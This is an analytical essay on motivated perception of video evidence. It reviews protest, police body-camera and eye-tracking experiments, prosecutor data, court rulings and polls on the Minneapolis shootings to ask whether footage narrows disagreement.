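The two worldview scales from the *Scott* survey together divided respondents into four groups. A passage from the article's results, which a reader posted on Hacker News, gives the share of each group that saw protesters blocking pedestrians.

| Worldview | Told "abortion clinic" | Told "recruitment centre" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 |
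| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 |

Both egalitarian groups saw more blocking when they thought the crowd opposed abortion, while both hierarchical groups saw more when they thought it opposed the military's rule on gay and lesbian recruits. Verdicts and answers about screaming in pedestrians' faces followed a similar pattern.

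The 45% figure for egalitarian individualists is much higher than the researchers' own summary suggests. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, Kahan and colleagues write that this group "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim that protesters were blocking access to the recruitment centre. If 45% of them saw blocking, only a modest majority dismissed it. The summary may refer to a different question, since obstructing a building is not quite the same as blocking pedestrians.

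The gap between egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians reversed with the story. Egalitarian individualists were 37 points more likely to see blocking at the clinic and 29 points less likely to see it at the recruitment centre. Hierarchical individualists saw more blocking than egalitarian communitarians under both stories, by 6 points at the clinic and 48 at the recruitment centre. *Key Insight* describes both pairs as disagreeing under each story, but a 6-point gap is small. Perhaps the second pair has mixed views on abortion, since someone can prefer a traditional social order and still think that strangers should keep out of a woman's decisions.

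### Why the swap is stronger evidence than a gap

Kahan and colleagues found a 37-point gap between egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians under the clinic story, and the gap reversed under the recruitment story. The clinic result alone would have had many possible explanations. Egalitarian individualists might object sooner to anyone who crowds a stranger on a pavement, use the word "blocking" more loosely, or have walked past more demonstrations. Each of these is a lasting trait of the viewer and would push the answers the same way whatever the crowd was protesting about, so a lasting trait cannot explain both results. Sommers could not rule out lasting traits this way with his police clips, because people who identified with the police gave the more favourable account every time.

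The story alone cannot explain the swap either. The four groups' figures average 58% for the clinic and 59% for the recruitment centre, so neither story made the crowd look more obstructive overall than the other. If people generally expected anti-abortion protesters to be more obstructive, all four groups should have seen more blocking at the clinic. How much blocking viewers saw depended on the combination of the story and their values.

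The combination could still have worked in several ways. An egalitarian may sincerely believe that opponents of abortion often obstruct clinics, and a hierarch may believe the same of campus activists. Each would then interpret an ambiguous scene based on what they believe such people usually do, which is different from wanting them to be guilty. Tappin and colleagues' warning about labels applies here. To address this problem, Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* later set out an experimental design intended to separate politically motivated reasoning from an honest attempt to weigh new evidence against earlier beliefs.

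Some of the answers may also have been expressive responding. One commenter on Hacker News suspects that people who say "protesters did not block the road" often mean that the protesters did block it and were right to. The subjects were supposed to be judging a lawsuit, which gives some reason to doubt that this was widespread, but they had nothing to lose by giving a partisan answer.

The design also included no viewers who were told nothing about the protesters' cause. It is therefore unclear whether egalitarian individualists saw blocking at the clinic that a neutral viewer would have missed, overlooked blocking at the recruitment centre that a neutral viewer would have noticed, or both.

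### Whether "blocking" is a fact

Like "shove" at the stadium gate, "blocking" expresses a judgment as well as describing a movement. Suppose a shouting protester stands an arm's length from a door, and a woman walks around him and goes in. One viewer says he did not block her, because blocking means making entry impossible, while another says he did, because nobody should have to step around a shouting stranger to get in.

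Another Hacker News commenter describes a university campus protest over the war in Gaza. Demonstrators camped on a central path, and some tried to stop people from walking through. Other routes were slightly longer. People who agreed on these facts still disagreed about whether anyone had been "blocked", depending on which side they supported.

Part of the effect in *They Saw a Protest* could therefore come from viewers who saw the same movements but needed less evidence, or a milder obstruction, before saying that people they disliked had blocked someone. That would be a shift in their criterion with no change in their sensitivity. Like the football counts, the published percentages cannot separate the two without an independent record of when a protester stood in someone's path.

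Other questions in such a case are even further removed from what a camera records. In an extract reprinted in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update*, Kahan and colleagues list among the "critical determinations of fact" whether protesters meant to intimidate or only to persuade, and whether onlookers feared an assault or were merely angry, offended or ashamed.

The ambiguity of "blocking" is a serious problem only for the claim in the title, that different viewers *saw* different protests. It matters less for the researchers' legal argument. Under the law, jurors decide whether protesters obstructed or intimidated people so that the verdict will not depend on the protesters' message. If jurors count milder conduct as obstruction when they dislike the protesters, the verdict depends on the message even if all the jurors saw the same movements. Kahan and colleagues conclude that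 constitutional theorists have written too much about what free-speech standards should say and too little about the psychology of the people who apply them.

Reimer (2025) found that people sometimes consider the same protest action, such as blocking a road, more acceptable when they agree with the protesters' aim, even if nobody disputes what the protesters did. Conservative participants were somewhat more tolerant of actions by people who wanted to restrict abortion than of the same actions by people who opposed restrictions. But they found each action equally unacceptable whether the protest was for or against defunding the police. If the cause can affect people's judgment when they are simply told that a road was blocked, some subjects in *They Saw a Protest* may have been judging whether the protesters' behavior was acceptable when the researchers asked them about blocking.

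### A police report that contradicts the camera

Experimenters can reduce this difficulty by asking about things that are plainly not in the recording. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) gave some viewers a police report containing false details, then tested whether watching the footage had corrected these errors.

The footage was six minutes of real body camera video from an officer in Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, who had gone to a hotel to remove a drunk young man. The man rambles and will not cooperate, but he is clearly not violent. The officer strikes him with a baton until he is on the ground, trying to shield himself. Both men are white. The researchers obtained the officer's written report through a freedom-of-information request. In it, he claimed that the man had turned on him as if to fight and had elbowed him, but the footage supports neither claim.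 The researchers then added a detail of their own, that the officer had noticed a knife in the man's pocket. As a check, they asked 43 other people about the footage, and all of them said the man had no knife.

In the first experiment, 408 Americans recruited online read the report, watched the footage, or did both in either order. Beforehand, about half learned only that the police had arrested the man. The rest also learned that the officer had been fired and charged with aggravated assault. The real officer did lose his job and face an assault charge. After a five-minute card-flipping task, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with at least one option that came from the report and conflicted with the footage. One question was "What weapon, if any, did civilian have?"

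On average, people who only watched the footage chose a false answer about 0.3 times out of six, people who only read the report did so about 3.5 times, and people who did both did so about twice. A second experiment, with 947 participants, added a group who weren't told how the incident ended. The table gives that experiment's averages, with the added group in the first column of figures. Ratings of the officer run from 1 (least favourable) to 9 (most favourable).

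| What participants received | False answers (0–6) | Rating of officer, no outcome given | Rating of officer, told he was fired and charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 3.48 | 6.64 | 5.98 |
| Footage only | 0.48 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| Report, then footage | 2.40 | 5.77 | 5.27 |
| Footage, then report | 2.80 | 5.39 | 4.46 |

Watching the footage reduced false answers, but many remained. The officer's version also led people who had watched the footage to rate him more favorably, by 0.3 to 0.7 of a point when they heard no outcome. In the first experiment, however, people with both sources rated him almost exactly as people with only the footage did, so the effect on false answers is the more dependable result.

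Reading the report before the video could direct a viewer's attention to the man's elbows and pockets, but reading it afterwards can't change where she looked. Yet in the first experiment, the number of false answers did not differ significantly between the two orders. Much of the effect must therefore come from what people remembered or inferred later. Jones and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They argue that memory does not record the source of each detail, so a knife in a report can later seem like a knife in a film.

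Some of the false answers may not be memories. One question asked why the officer might have been afraid of the man, and a participant could choose the knife because the officer gave that reason. A body camera can also miss what is in someone's pocket, so a participant who trusted the officer might reason that he was close enough to see what the camera missed. That participant would be wrong about this incident without misremembering the footage.

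Participants who read the report before watching the film, however, were slightly more accurate on basic questions about the incident than those who only watched, probably because the film never explicitly states why the officer made the arrest. A rule against reading any written account would also have kept this information from viewers.

Jones and colleagues also measured prior attitudes with a scale of identification with the police, much like the one Sommers used. In the first experiment, people who identified more strongly with the police thought better of the officer and worse of the civilian (p < .001 for both). The link with false answers was much weaker. The researchers write in their summary that identification predicted how much of the officer's version people recalled, but in the main analysis the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = .078). It became significant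 only when they removed a measure of how much people enjoy hard thinking. Identification mattered most for people who read the report and then watched the footage, and even there the evidence was thin (p = .044). A separate scale of bias towards the prosecution predicted both kinds of answer.

Learning what had happened to the officer changed people's opinions of him without changing the facts they chose. In the first experiment, the outcome made no significant difference to the number of false answers. In the second, people who saw only the footage rated him 5.09 if they heard no outcome, 4.83 if they heard only that the man had been arrested, and 3.82 if they heard that the officer had been fired and charged. News of the arrest added little to what viewers could guess from the film, which ends with the officer shouting at the man to put his hands behind his back. News of the firing and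 charges lowered ratings more, but part of that effect may be reasonable, since an employer and a prosecutor who have investigated may know things that a viewer does not.

### Lawyers who describe the video first

Jurors usually hear about a recording from people who want them to interpret it in a particular way. *Effects of Verbal Framing of Video and Attitudes Toward Police* (Park, Feigenson and Cheng, 2024) used a real case in which an officer was tried for murder after shooting dead an unarmed driver at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera had recorded the shooting. Mock jurors heard opening statements in which the prosecution or the defence described the video, and then judged the evidence.

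Participants who heard the prosecution's description held the officer significantly more responsible for the driver's death than those who did not. The descriptions also changed what participants reported seeing, and in some instances made them more likely to agree with unambiguously false statements about the video. This is stronger evidence than the question about blocking, because loose use of a word can't make these statements true. It does not establish that the lawyers changed what participants saw as the video played, since participants may have mistaken a lawyer's description for their own memory of the scene.

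Park and colleagues traced the effect of attitudes toward the police on judgments of responsibility through the inferences participants drew from the video and the emotions they felt about it. Their summary of the results does not list the factual statements among the things that attitudes affected. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, identification with the police clearly affected opinions of the people involved but only weakly affected answers about details. In Sommers's clips, the gap was smaller for factual statements than for verdicts on the officer.

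The subjects in *They Saw a Protest* had no reason to doubt what they heard about the protest's cause, but mock jurors know that a prosecutor giving an opening statement is arguing for a conviction and can discount the description of the video accordingly. The opening statement still affected their answers. This is the more worrying result for courts, which commonly let lawyers tell jurors what a video will show before they play it.

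### Small groups and missing replications

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of *They Saw a Protest* using the same film, the same two stories and the same questions, so the findings of the best-known experiment of its kind still rest on one sample of about 200 people.

Dividing 200 people among four worldviews and two stories gives eight groups with an average of 25 people each. The groups were probably not equal in size, but assuming they were gives a rough idea of how imprecise the percentages are. With 25 people in a group, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The 31-point drop among egalitarian individualists could plausibly be anything from 5 points to 57. The 21-point shifts among egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists are compatible with no change.

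The evidence that opposed groups swapped positions is stronger than the evidence that any single group shifted. From one story to the other, the gap between egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians moved by 66 points, with a margin of error of about 36. The gap between the other two groups moved by 42 points, with a similar margin. The story probably did affect opposed groups differently, but the true effect may be well below the published one, because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

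Jones and colleagues planned for larger groups. Their first experiment also had eight cells, and they calculated that they needed 45 people in each for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect; they got 49 to 56. Their second experiment had 74 to 82 people in each of twelve cells and replicated the main finding about false details, although the same team ran both experiments with the same six minutes of footage.

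Related studies support parts of the protest result but do not replicate it. The closest, *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* (*PLOS ONE*), examines how partisans perceive the same protest and whether inaccurate memories make it seem more extreme. Reimer's experiments concern whether protesters' actions are acceptable, not what viewers saw. In a study that used no footage, the original team next examined whether cultural worldviews affect how judges read ambiguous statutes.

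A direct replication would be fairly cheap, because the film already exists and online panels are large. With 100 people in each cell, the margin of error would fall to about 10 points. Comparison with an extra group told nothing about the cause would show whether viewers see more blocking in protests they dislike or less in protests they support.

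## Whether video narrows disagreement, in experiments and in real cases

Viewers can disagree about a recording and still disagree less than they would without one. Nobody filmed Darren Wilson, a white police officer, shooting Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. In a poll taken there three months later, which Sommers cites, 71% of white respondents and 9% of Black respondents believed that Wilson had suffered a serious injury before he fired. Many commentators thought that a camera on Wilson's uniform would have prevented the disagreement. President Obama soon announced a programme to buy 50,000 body cameras, and 87% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that such cameras were a good idea.

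Supporters of the cameras in effect predicted that prior attitudes would matter less once everyone could watch the event. The studies of the football film, the Georgia car chase and the protest cannot test this, because they had no comparison group that learned about the same event in another way.

### Footage compared with written accounts

Sommers's survey about the three police clips has the same limitation. Identification with the police predicted answers about fairness more strongly than answers about facts, and the survey had no separate scale for subjective inferences, such as whether a citizen was dangerous.

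Sommers also published the results for each factual statement, and they look less like wishful seeing than the averages do. There were 18 statements, six about each of three clips. On 12 of them the average answer favoured the police, so bias towards the officers and more careful watching would have moved answers in the same direction. The other six are more informative because the average answer went against the police. On four of these, people who identified with the police leaned slightly further than other viewers towards the unfavourable answer. For example, they were more likely to say that the officers had used physical force on the aggressive man and that the confused man had complied. On the remaining two they leaned slightly the other way.

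It is therefore hard to argue that people who identified strongly with the police denied whatever made the officers look bad. They may have paid closer attention, or they may have answered every question more firmly while people who identified less with the police stayed nearer the middle of the scale.

To compare video with other evidence, Sommers ran a second study about a real death. In 2009 a sheriff's deputy in Louisiana stopped a 42-year-old white motorist, Donel Stogner, suspected him of hiding something in his fist, and choked him to death in the struggle that followed. The sheriff's office released the dashboard recording and argued that the deputy had followed procedure. Sommers recruited 246 American adults online, measured their identification with the police, and gave each of them one of four kinds of evidence:

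- a 49-second clip from the recording, which ends while Stogner is still struggling;
- two accounts of the same events, one in the deputy's voice and one in Stogner's;
- one account by a neutral eyewitness;
- the deputy's account alone.

For the neutral account, Sommers asked people who knew nothing about the research to watch the clip and describe it, then used two of their descriptions. Even these differ on an important point, because only one writer reported that the man shoved something into his mouth.

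The participants then rated four sets of statements. The factual statements included "The officer hit the citizen", and the subjective ones covered inferences such as whether the citizen was probably armed. The fairness and global statements were much like those in the larger survey. The table shows how much pro-police judgment rose with each extra point of identification, so a smaller number means that attitudes mattered less.

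| Judgment | Video clip | Both sides' accounts | Neutral eyewitness | Deputy's account only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Subjective | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Global | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

On factual statements, attitudes influenced people who watched the clip less than half as much as people who read only the deputy's account (p = .015), but they had just as little influence on people who read both sides. On subjective statements, attitudes also had less influence with the clip than with the deputy's account, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .065). On fairness, the clip did not reliably reduce the influence of attitudes compared with any of the written accounts. On global judgments, attitudes had less influence with the clip than with the neutral account (p = .023), though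 only one of the two eyewitness descriptions produced that difference.

Sommers concluded that there was no strong evidence that video reduces the influence of attitudes, but there is also no strong evidence that it doesn't. Each group had only about 60 people, and the results comparing the clip with the neutral account on factual statements are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for video to a large advantage. On three of the four kinds of judgment, the figure for video is the lowest or tied for the lowest in its row. The comparison with the deputy's account is also weaker because Sommers added that group later in the same week, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

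Still, that is the most important comparison when an encounter turns deadly. Stogner could not give his side of the story. Without a recording, a jury in such a case may hear only from the officer, and footage helped most with the facts in that situation.

Video also made some participants more certain. Sommers asked participants how confident they were in their verdict and how hard it would be to talk them out of it. Strong identifiers who watched the clip scored about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on this measure than those who read any of the written accounts. The clip made no significant difference among weak identifiers, and Sommers could not explain why only one side became more certain. If the same happens in a jury room, footage could make some jurors harder to persuade without narrowing their disagreement with the others.

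### Attitudes among people who watched, and among people who only read

Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *What do you see?*, measured both attitudes to the police and the effect of camera position. They staged an arrest in which a man pulls away from an officer, falls backwards, hits his head and has a seizure. They showed the 91-second scene to 330 students at the University of Ottawa, from one of three camera positions or from all three, and asked how threatening and how justified each man's behaviour was.

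Camera position made no significant difference on average. Attitudes made a small difference. Students who believed that the police treat people fairly were more likely to think the officer's actions justified (a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and students with more anti-authoritarian views were less likely to think so (−0.28). Students' beliefs about the fairness and lawfulness of the police were almost unrelated to how threatening the officer looked to them. In this study too, attitudes were more closely related to evaluation than to description.

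Most of the students agreed that the officer had behaved reasonably, and average ratings of his actions ran from 5.3 to 5.9 out of 7. Attitudes therefore had less room to affect the ratings than they would with a more divisive incident. Korva and colleagues also asked about attitudes after the film, although they found no sign that the order of the questionnaires or a crossword puzzle in between changed the answers. In some analyses, beliefs about the police predicted ratings of the bystander's footage but not of the body camera footage, though this pattern explained only 2 or 3% of the variation. Nobody in the study read a written account instead of watching, so the study cannot show whether any of the recordings narrowed disagreement.

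Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025) ran two experiments with 1,580 people in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*. In the first, 1,372 people read an invented report by an officer who believed that a man had a knife and shot him in the leg. They saw no footage. Some were told that a police review of the body camera video had found a visible knife, and the rest that it had found none.

When the report and the video supposedly matched, 18% thought a court should find the officer guilty, compared with 46% when they conflicted. But learning of the conflict, that no knife was visible, also widened the disagreement between people who identified more and less strongly with the police. Each extra point of identification lowered support for charging the officer by 0.21 of a point on a seven-point scale when the evidence matched, and by 0.48 when it did not. People who identified more strongly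 also thought it less likely that he had lied.

In the second experiment, 208 people watched the six minutes of film from the Georgia hotel that Jones and colleagues had used in 2017. They also read the officer's real report, to which the researchers had again added a mention of a knife, and were told that the film and the report either matched or conflicted. Those told of a conflict trusted the report less, but they were no more likely to want the officer charged or found guilty. Each extra point of identification with the police still lowered support for charging him by 0.62 and cut the odds of a guilty judgment by 40%.

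Attitudes therefore influenced people who had watched the footage at least as much as people who had only heard about it. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this does not show that watching increased the influence of attitudes. The officer in the invented report fired a gun, while the one in the film used a baton. The film was also open to interpretation, and 36 people in a pilot test rated the officer's actions 3.6 on average, close to the middle of a scale from unjustified to justified. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people who had not seen the video imagined a much clearer contradiction than any real camera would have recorded.

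A question left over by accident from the first experiment asked whether the officer had accurately described his own experience when he said that the man looked about to lunge at him. The second report did not mention a lunge, and in the film the man walks away. People who identified more strongly with the police were still more likely to accept the claim. Anderson and colleagues do not know whether the question distorted these people's memories or whether these people gave the officer the benefit of the doubt.

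Attitudes also affected how much people wanted to rely on the video. In the second experiment, 93% said jurors should give more weight to the footage than to the officer's report, but each extra point of identification more than halved the odds of choosing the footage. A recording is unlikely to settle an argument between people who disagree about whether to trust it over the officer. Both experiments measured identification at the end, so some of those answers could reflect what participants had just learned about the officer. The researchers think this is unlikely because the same pattern appeared in earlier studies.

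### Prosecutors before and after body cameras

In an experiment, people usually watch a clip once and nothing depends on their answer. Prosecutors watch footage as part of their work, often next to the arresting officer's report, and know that the defence lawyer has the same footage. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, surveyed 203 prosecutors in North Carolina and linked their answers to 505,787 cases they had handled over about 25 years. Police forces in the state adopted body cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, largely depending on when they got the funding. This let the researchers compare changes in places that had just adopted cameras with changes over the same period in places that had not.

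The relevant prior attitude in this study was trust in police reports. Each prosecutor estimated how often they felt certain of what the defendant had done from reading the report alone. The average estimate was 58% of cases, but some prosecutors generally took reports to be accurate and complete, while others often questioned them.

Before the cameras arrived, more trusting prosecutors, those who were more often certain, had larger gaps between the incarceration rates of their Black and white defendants than colleagues who received cases from the same rotation. Most offices assign cases in turn, so differences in the defendants each prosecutor received are unlikely to explain this. After the cameras arrived, the racial gap shrank for both trusting and sceptical prosecutors, to a level that only the most sceptical had reached before.

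Across the counties that adopted cameras, the incarceration rate for Black residents fell by 10.5%, with no significant change for white residents. Harrington and Shaffer attribute only about a sixth of the fall to changes in arrests and the rest to later decisions, such as whether to charge, dismiss or seek prison.

They also interviewed fourteen prosecutors and three judges, whose stories suggest how footage might do this. One judge recalled a report that a driver had been weaving. On the video, the driver seemed only to be following a bend in the road, as the judge had done on the way to work that morning. A prosecutor described an officer who had justified a stop by "furtive movements" when the man on the video was just sitting there. Experiences like these may also change how a prosecutor reads the next report. The share of cases in which prosecutors were certain after reading the report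 was about 4.5 percentage points lower for each additional year they had worked with body cameras, although the evidence is weak (p = .09).

This result fits what Sommers found in the Stogner study. Before body cameras, prosecutors in most cases had little more than the officer's report, much like the participants who read only the deputy's account. Attitudes mattered most in that group, and video had its clearest advantage when compared with it. A prosecutor who already has several independent witnesses probably gains less from a recording.

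But Harrington and Shaffer did not ask prosecutors what they saw in any particular video, so they could not tell whether trusting and sceptical prosecutors read the same footage alike. They offer two explanations for the narrowing. Prosecutors may have used the recordings to check the reports, or officers who knew a camera was running may have written more accurate reports. If the reports improved, a trusting prosecutor would reach fairer decisions without watching any video. The survey also took place in 2020, after the cases had ended and many prosecutors had used the cameras, so those cases may have shaped some of the attitudes it measured.

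### What later courts did with unclear footage

Judges face a problem similar to the prosecutors' when one side in a lawsuit asks them to decide the case from a recording, without a trial. Under Scott v. Harris, they need not accept a party's story if the record "blatantly" contradicts it. That rule is easy to apply when everyone interprets the recording the same way, but it offers little guidance when the recording is of poor quality.

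In Witt v. West Virginia State Police (2011), the federal appeals court for West Virginia and nearby states read the rule narrowly. A man claimed that state troopers had beaten him after he stopped running and surrendered, while the troopers said he had resisted. The recording from their patrol car was poor and had no sound. The court held that the footage had to rule out the man's account, not just offer some support to the officers. This recording did not rule it out, so the dispute remained one for a jury.

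Judges sometimes decide cases without a jury even when the footage is unclear. In 2017 New York police officers shot and killed Miguel Richards during a check on his welfare, and reported that he had a knife and a firearm. Anderson and colleagues describe body camera footage in which Richards stands in the corner of his bedroom and it is impossible to tell whether he is holding one weapon, two or none. A judge in a civil lawsuit ruled in 2024 that the officers' actions were justified. Such a ruling is possible because the legal test for police use of force is what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without the benefit of hindsight. That test depends on what an officer could reasonably have believed Richards held, which may differ from what he actually held.

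Even the narrow reading in Witt depends on a judge's opinion of how clear the footage is. Scalia and Stevens both found the chase tape clear but read it in opposite ways. A rule that reserves summary judgment for clear recordings will prevent the worst mistakes with dark and silent ones. It protects much less when a judge finds a recording clear and does not realise that others would not.

### Polls after the Minneapolis shootings

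Days after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, 82% of registered voters said they had seen a video of the shooting, according to Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026), a poll published on 13 January. Of all voters polled, 53% thought the shooting was not justified, 35% thought it was, and 12% gave no opinion.

In the Quinnipiac poll, Republicans thought the shooting justified by 77% to 10%, while Democrats thought it unjustified by 92% to 4%, as did independents by 59% to 28% (Fox 5 DC, *Majority of voters think Minneapolis shooting was not justified, new poll shows*). Marquette Law School (2026), which polled adults nationwide rather than registered voters, found that 62% thought it unjustified and 37% thought it justified, again with a large gap between the parties.

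Republicans and Democrats differed by 73 points on whether the Minneapolis shooting was justified, even though nearly everyone had access to video of it. Black and white residents of Ferguson, who had no video of Brown's death, differed by 62 points. These figures don't show that video made disagreement worse, because one poll compared parties across the country on a question of judgment and the other compared races in one town on a question of fact. But the Minneapolis figures make it hard to argue that circulating a recording widely is enough to produce agreement.

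On 24 January federal agents in Minneapolis fatally shot another person, Alex Pretti. Quinnipiac University (2026) published a poll on 4 February that, judging by its date, concerns his death. Sixty-two percent of voters thought the shooting unjustified and 22% thought it justified. Opinion overall was much less evenly divided than after Good's death, but the parties had not necessarily converged. If Republicans made up a third of the voters and accounted for nearly all of the 22%, about two-thirds of them would still have called the shooting justified.

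### A recording that most people read the same way

Opinion was far less divided after a police officer, Michael Slager, killed Walter Scott in North Charleston, South Carolina, in April 2015. (The Scott in Scott v. Harris was a different man, a deputy.) Slager had stopped him for a broken taillight, and claimed that he fired because Scott had taken his Taser and he felt threatened. A passer-by's video then emerged, showing Scott running away, fifteen to twenty feet from Slager, when Slager opened fire. Afterwards Slager picks something up and drops it beside the body, and some viewers concluded that he was planting the Taser.

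Prosecutors quickly charged Slager with murder. Sommers quotes a commentator who saw "hardly the typical closing of ranks" around him by other police officers. This evidence shows how officials and fellow officers reacted, not how opinion divided by party, but an officer would normally expect their support. The agreement had limits, though, as a state jury failed to reach a verdict in 2016. Slager later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence.

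In another case from 2015, a University of Cincinnati officer, Ray Tensing, shot the motorist Samuel DuBose in the head and claimed DuBose's car had been dragging him. Tensing's body camera footage appeared to contradict him, and a grand jury indicted him for murder. The county prosecutor told reporters he would probably have believed Tensing without the footage. Two trial juries later could not agree on a verdict, and the prosecution dropped the case.

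Both recordings could be used to check a claim that the officer's defence depended heavily on. A camera pointed the right way can show whether a man is running away or a car is dragging an officer. In Good's case, much of the argument was about what she intended and how much danger the agent was in. Sommers expects video to be most decisive when someone has lied about what happened, and least decisive when honest observers interpret the same events differently.

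The two cases also differed in how leaders responded. Hardly anyone with authority defended Slager once the video was public. *Majority of Americans say ICE agent's shooting of Good was unjustified* (Guskin, 2026) describes polls taken while the Trump administration was defending the agent who shot Good. Republicans who watched that video could hear from leaders they trusted that the agent had done nothing wrong. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people agreed more about Scott's shooting because the recording was clearer or because there was less political argument about it.

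### Separating the video from the commentary

Even within a single case, it is hard to tell from polls whether a recording changed people's minds. If people who have seen it hold different opinions from people who have not, the recording may be the reason. But people who seek out such videos also tend to follow the news, and will have read headlines and heard politicians discuss the case. Many will have come across the clip in a post with a description of what it showed. Party affects which outlets they use and what they hear there, as well as how they interpret the footage. Outlets may also show different clips, or start the same clip at different moments.

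Almost everyone who has watched the recording has also heard commentary about it, so polling only those people does not separate the effects of the two. Pollsters also cannot go back and question people before they encountered either. They can, however, show the recording to a random group. In its January poll on Good's death, YouGov asked a randomly chosen half of its respondents to watch two short videos before answering any questions about the encounter. The table compares those who watched with the half who were not asked to.

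| Answer about the encounter | Group | No video offered | Shown the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow orders | Democrats | 27% | 47% |
| Good did not follow orders | Independents | 45% | 65% |
| Good did not threaten agents | Republicans | 9% | 24% |
| Good did not threaten agents | Independents | 46% | 60% |
| Good was not trying to run over an agent | Republicans | 14% | 23% |
| Good was not trying to run over an agent | Independents | 49% | 61% |
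| The shooting was not justified | Republicans | 16% | 24% |
| The shooting was not justified | Independents | 53% | 64% |

Members of each party moved towards an answer that the other party favoured. Independents became more likely to say both that Good had disobeyed the agents and that the shooting was unjustified. This looks more like people learning details from a recording than looking for evidence to support their own side. But only about a quarter of Republicans thought the shooting unjustified after watching, and YouGov describes the narrowing as slight.

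YouGov acknowledges a flaw in the comparison: about 10% of the people asked to watch the videos refused, and the figures for viewers leave them out. Refusals alone cannot explain the results, however. Among Republicans, 93% agreed to watch. Even if the other 7% all thought the shooting was justified, 22% of all Republicans asked to watch would have called it unjustified, compared with 16% of those not asked to watch.

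Chance is a more serious worry. If the poll had about 1,600 respondents, as is usual for this series, each half of each party would contain roughly 250 people. An eight-point difference between groups of that size is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, but the fifteen-point difference on whether Good threatened the agents is much larger. YouGov also published these comparisons for only some of its questions, and not for whether the car had touched an agent.

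Most participants had seen video of the shooting before, and the clips affected their views as well. Among Republicans who had already seen video, 24% of those shown the clips thought the shooting unjustified, compared with 11% of those not shown them. Perhaps they had seen only a fragment the first time, or had forgotten details. They may also have based their earlier impression largely on how others described the video, and looked more closely when a pollster showed them the footage before asking about it. YouGov cannot distinguish these explanations, because it randomised only the extra viewing. Both groups had already had more than a week of commentary. Measuring the effect of that commentary would require randomising it too, as Park and colleagues did with the lawyers' opening statements.

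## Eye tracking and laboratory tests of where the difference arises

A poll like YouGov's cannot record where viewers look, but an eye tracker can, using a camera near the screen to follow their pupils and work out many times a second which part of the picture they are looking at. In *Justice is not blind*, Granot, Balcetis and colleagues (2014) secretly tracked participants' eyes to find out why people who have watched the same fight recommend different punishments.

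The researchers tested two opposing predictions. Under the "attention unites" hypothesis, people disagree because some of them barely looked at the person they are judging, so closer attention should bring their opinions together. Under the "attention divides" hypothesis, close attention gives people more material to interpret in line with their loyalties, so it should drive their opinions apart.

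### Watching the officer

The first experiment had 152 participants, who were New York University undergraduates and people from the surrounding community, according to Pacific Standard's *Let's Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices*. They filled out a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with the police, then watched a silent 45-second film of a real altercation between an officer and a civilian. Previous viewers' ratings of the clip had left it unclear whether the officer had done anything wrong. The participants then reported how incriminating they found his actions and how severely they thought he should be punished.

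Among people who had looked at the officer a great deal, those who identified weakly with the police wanted a harsher punishment than those who identified strongly. Identification made no such difference among people whose eyes had wandered around the screen.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who seldom looked at the officer gave him an average punishment of 3.5 out of 7, whether they identified with the police weakly or strongly. Among people who watched him closely, weak identifiers gave an average of 4.7 and strong identifiers 3.3. Gaze by itself has little effect on the overall average here, and identification makes a difference only among people who watched the officer closely.

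The New Republic reported that in the study, watching the officer more was linked to punishing him more only among people who did not identify with the police, not across the whole sample. The gap between the groups may therefore have opened mostly because these viewers became harsher, while those who identified with the police changed little.

However, the participants chose where to look, and people who stare at a police officer for 45 seconds may differ from people who don't. They might be more suspicious, or have stronger opinions about the police. The second experiment removed this choice by randomly assigning 139 people to focus on either the officer or the civilian in a different video, in which the officer's conduct was open to question. Identification again predicted punishment among those who focused on the officer, but not among those who focused on the civilian.

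The gap between trusting and distrustful viewers was largest among people who were all told to watch the officer. If the gap had arisen only because distrustful viewers looked at the officer's hands while trusting viewers looked at the civilian, giving everyone the same person to watch should have shrunk it. Viewers could still have looked at different parts of the officer, such as his hands or his feet, but a good part of the disagreement probably arose after their eyes had landed on him.

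Like Sommers, the researchers could not assign people's identification with the police, so the third experiment used invented loyalties to groups with which participants had no history. According to Yale Daily News, participants took a fake personality test that placed them on one side of a conflict between two people. They then watched a fight that the researchers had staged with actors and passed off as a real incident in the laboratory. Once more, loyalty influenced punishment among participants who often looked at the member of the other group, but the researchers found no such relationship among those who seldom did.

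The experiments complement one another, but none randomly assigned both gaze and loyalty. The researchers assigned gaze and measured identification in the second experiment, then assigned group membership and tracked gaze in the third. Assigning both in one experiment would be the cleanest test of the claim that close attention makes loyalty matter more.

### What viewers remembered

Granot and colleagues also asked participants what the people in the videos had done. Participants' interpretations of the actions and the accuracy of their recall both helped account statistically for the combined effect of gaze and identification on punishment. This suggests that a loyal or hostile viewer watches someone closely, interprets and remembers that person's actions with a bias, and then punishes accordingly. The order could also be partly reversed, because someone who has already decided that the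 officer deserves punishment may remember his actions as worse than they were.

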